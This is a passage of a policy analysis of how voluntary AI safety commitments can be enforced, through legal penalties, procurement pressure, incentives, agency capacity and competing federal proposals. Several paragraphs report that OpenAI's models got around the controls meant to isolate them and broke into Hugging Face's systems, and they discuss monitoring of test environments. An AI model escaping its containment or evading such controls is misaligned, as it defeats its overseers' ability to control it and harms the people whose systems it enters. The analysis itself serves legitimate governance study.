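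A developer that falsely claimed to have an internal safety team would be in a position like Zoom's. A developer that announces it is dropping a promise faces much less legal risk, because consumers can no longer rely on the promise. The FTC would also have to show that a false claim mattered to customers, which is easier for a claim about encryption than for one about a committee of directors.

Securities law protects investors from false statements, including investors in private companies. In 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had twice stolen its data. General assurances rarely lead to such penalties. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the insurer Cigna's statements about its commitment to following the law were too generic for investors to rely on. In the SEC's case against SolarWinds,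 a judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024 but kept those about a security statement on the company's website, which described specific practices such as its password rules. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer noncommittal words such as "may".

A contract can make the same promise enforceable by a particular customer. Delta Air Lines sued the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 after a faulty update disabled Delta's computers and forced it to cancel thousands of flights. Delta put its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited CrowdStrike's liability to a few million. A bank buying an AI service could demand a warranty that the developer had completed its tests, but the developer would probably insist on a similar limit. Public pledges are not made to a customer who could enforce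 them. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* calls OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe "a commitment to nobody".

Government contracts carry a stronger penalty. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly misleads the government to obtain payment can owe three times the loss, and an insider who reveals the fraud gets a share of the money. The rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity, and the former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million. The Act increases both *p* and *s* because it rewards the people most likely to know about a breach. This works only if officials first put the promise into a contract, as some in the administration wanted to do with model reviews in May 2026.

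Public criticism is the quickest penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment, and the least predictable. Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report with each significant new model, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, calling the release experimental. Journalists and researchers noticed, and Google published a six-page document about three weeks later. Criticism probably sped this up, but people were already using the model by then. Public pressure works best when the missing item is a document, because anyone can check whether it has been published.

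Congress could set a much larger penalty. *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue to report serious incidents and to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their most advanced models. Fines for violations could reach $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days. With a $600 million fine, the developer with no rival in the invented example would wait even if the chance of discovery were 20%, since *p* × *s* + *r* would be $160 million. With California's maximum of $1 million per violation, certain discovery would add only $1 million to the benefit of waiting.

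### The Department of War and Anthropic

A government that buys AI can also threaten to stop buying it. The Department of War had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in early 2026 it demanded the right to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its terms against using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day of the department's deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might exploit.

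Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington left a designation made under a separate law in effect while it considered the case.

The dispute is good evidence that a developer can lose far more than one contract by refusing the US government. The companies later invited to join the August 2026 testing framework had all seen the dispute, so they may not have felt entirely free to decline. But it concerned how the military could use a model, and there is no public evidence that any developer joined the framework for fear of losing federal business. Anthropic's case also shows that a company can refuse if it can afford the losses and legal fees.

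By penalising a company for keeping a limit it had set itself, the department raised *c* in the inequality. Procurement pressure can make a voluntary arrangement less voluntary without making anyone safer, because officials decide which promises they want kept. The courts restrained these officials, and so did their need for the technology. By April the NSA, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

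### What a company gains by complying

If penalties are weak, governments can try to increase *r*. They have information that developers want, such as which foreign groups are trying to steal model weights and how. A developer that cooperates with the NSA may get a warning that lets it stop a theft, which could easily be worth more than a month's profit. The prospect of a warning encourages a company to keep its promises only if officials would withhold the warning from a company that broke them, and they have good reason not to, because a stolen model endangers everyone, whichever company lost it.

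Participants also learn how the government's process works. Because the August framework is unpublished, only the companies that have read it can plan their releases around it. The Next Web counts this as an advantage for established developers. This advantage rewards taking part, but it disappears if the government publishes the text, and officials should not keep rules secret to preserve it.

A company can benefit directly from a good reputation. In the days after Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms, its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. The public could easily understand a dispute about surveillance and weapons. A company that quietly keeps a promise to restrict access to its model weights gets no such benefit, although business customers who ask detailed questions about security may notice.

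Legal protection is the benefit that legislators can most easily control. Since 2018, Ohio law has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they reasonably follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's. A 2021 Connecticut law protects such companies from punitive damages. Neither law requires companies to adopt a framework. A similar law for AI could protect a developer when someone misuses its model, provided the developer had kept its published safety commitments.

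A company could meet an easy standard and then be immune from lawsuits over a foreseeable disaster. OpenAI's June proposal rejects "blanket safe harbors", but Khan notes that it leaves open whether compliance would protect a developer completely or only count as evidence of reasonable care. Treating compliance as evidence would raise *r* by less than complete protection would, and would let a court decide that the standard had been inadequate.

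### Agencies that depend on the companies

CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 a year later, after the administration encouraged staff to leave and cut the agency's programmes. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was also absent when the White House announced the Super Intelligence Force. The task force has therefore asked developers to report incidents without including the agency that already collects such reports.

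A small staff also weakens regulators that can impose large penalties. According to The Next Web, a team of 36 people enforces the EU AI Act. In the United States, a draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects a greater shortage of people than of computing power, because running tests costs far less than training a model, and the specialists who design the tests can earn much more at AI companies. CAISI would have to hire from those companies, and some of its staff would later return to them. Khan recommends waiting periods between jobs and rules that keep officials off cases involving a former employer.

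OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would then be weakest when the agency was busiest. A short automatic extension would give CAISI time to finish but would delay the developer somewhat.

Agencies that rely on voluntary access also risk losing information if they punish a breach. If an official publicly criticises a developer in March, the company may not offer the agency its unreleased model in June. The early warnings about cryptography in 2026 show how valuable the information from such access can be. Developers can therefore realistically expect a lighter penalty than the agency's formal powers suggest.

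In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee note that the UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when officials and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no legal right to examine models and no power to halt their deployment. A legal right of access would let the institute criticise a company without risking access to the next model it wants to test, though the committee acknowledges that firms outside Britain's jurisdiction build most of the best models.

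Voluntary arrangements also depend on the people who run them. Otto (2026) reported in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* on 19 November that Cairncross, who had done much of the work with developers, was leaving. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, was reportedly due to replace him temporarily. If Davies takes over, companies may remember their informal promises to Cairncross differently.

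### Competing proposals for federal policy

Congress may soon reconsider this. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist.

Shortly before he left, Cairncross argued against direct regulation, saying that a government that enters the field will want "to adjust the dials directly" and will find it hard to stop (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). He thought this would slow innovation while the United States was ahead of China. He also said that engineering work on monitoring had increased tenfold since the Hugging Face break-in. One objection is that companies did this work only after their models had broken into someone else's systems, and could reduce it once public attention fades.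 Cairncross could reply that a law passed in July would have taken far longer to produce the same improvement. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) suggests a middle position, a compact between government and industry with clear accountability. This could keep the flexibility Cairncross wanted, provided that somebody had the authority to act on a breach.

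OpenAI wants more binding rules than Cairncross did. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, asks governments to require developers, model hosts, businesses that build on models, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI wants this because it believes defenders have a brief advantage before powerful hacking tools become widely available. In September, it also asked Congress to require alignment tests before deployment and prompt written notice whenever a model gets round its security controls.

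The Next Web objects that large developers already do everything on the September list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller competitors. This is a fair warning about the cost of audits and paperwork, but it is less convincing about security, because OpenAI's own models escaped its controls in July. Congress could also follow California and apply the most expensive duties only to companies with large revenues. OpenAI could also answer with the example of the two rivals, since both the public and a developer that expects to comply anyway benefit when the law makes that developer's competitors comply too.

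Anthropic has changed its position on when the government should be able to block a model. Khan reports that in June 2026 the company proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Anthropic also privately circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking or reversing a deployment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

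One reasonable argument for involving a court is that officials might use a power to block models against a developer they disliked, as the administration's export controls on Anthropic in June and its earlier dispute with the company show. But evidence of an imminent catastrophe may arrive too late to prevent it. A better compromise would let officials stop a release for a few days on their own authority and require a judge's approval for a longer delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay on 30 November against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves, so the company may yet accept something closer to its June proposal.

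Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the proposed role of government testing. Such testing would let someone other than the developer establish whether a model was dangerous, and so raise *p*.

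Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws. He argues that different rules in each state are costly and confusing. Khan, replying to the same demand in OpenAI's proposal, argues that if Congress cancels state laws before CAISI has working tests, developers will face neither set of rules for some years. Congress could avoid this by letting each state law lapse only when the federal rule that replaces it takes effect. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that until Congress acts, the states have both a political opening and a moral duty to do so. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, add that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

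*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes furthest in letting the government check a company's work for itself. It names no author, so readers cannot judge whose interests it might serve. Under its proposal, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level, much as the Department of Energy classifies nuclear hazards. Examiners embedded in the companies would check the safeguards while models were being built. The paper proposes embedding them because an investigation after an incident comes too late to prevent the harm.

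The scale would be difficult to set because, as Khan points out, nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control, one of the three dangers it would cover. Officials who had to publish levels within six months might choose numbers with little scientific basis. They could start with cyberattacks, for which tests exist, and the paper does propose checking the levels against real incidents. Its penalties would apply more narrowly than its examinations. A company could face civil liability for knowingly concealing serious risks or recklessly ignoring warnings, but this provision appears under the rules for military and intelligence AI, so Congress would have to extend it to cover a developer that hid the same danger in a consumer product.

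The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, bases its framework on ordinary computer security. McKinney and Python argue that some of the world's largest technology companies failed to take long-established precautions that would probably have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian healthcare system's website. A rule requiring such precautions would be easier to enforce than a promise to manage "severe risk", because an inspector can check, for example, whether a test machine has an internet connection.

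According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, its models got around controls meant to isolate them, so a checklist written for human intruders may miss what an AI agent will try. The EFF's complaint about late detection still holds, because a developer that cannot foresee every way out of a test environment can watch the traffic leaving it and cut the connection when something unexpected appears.
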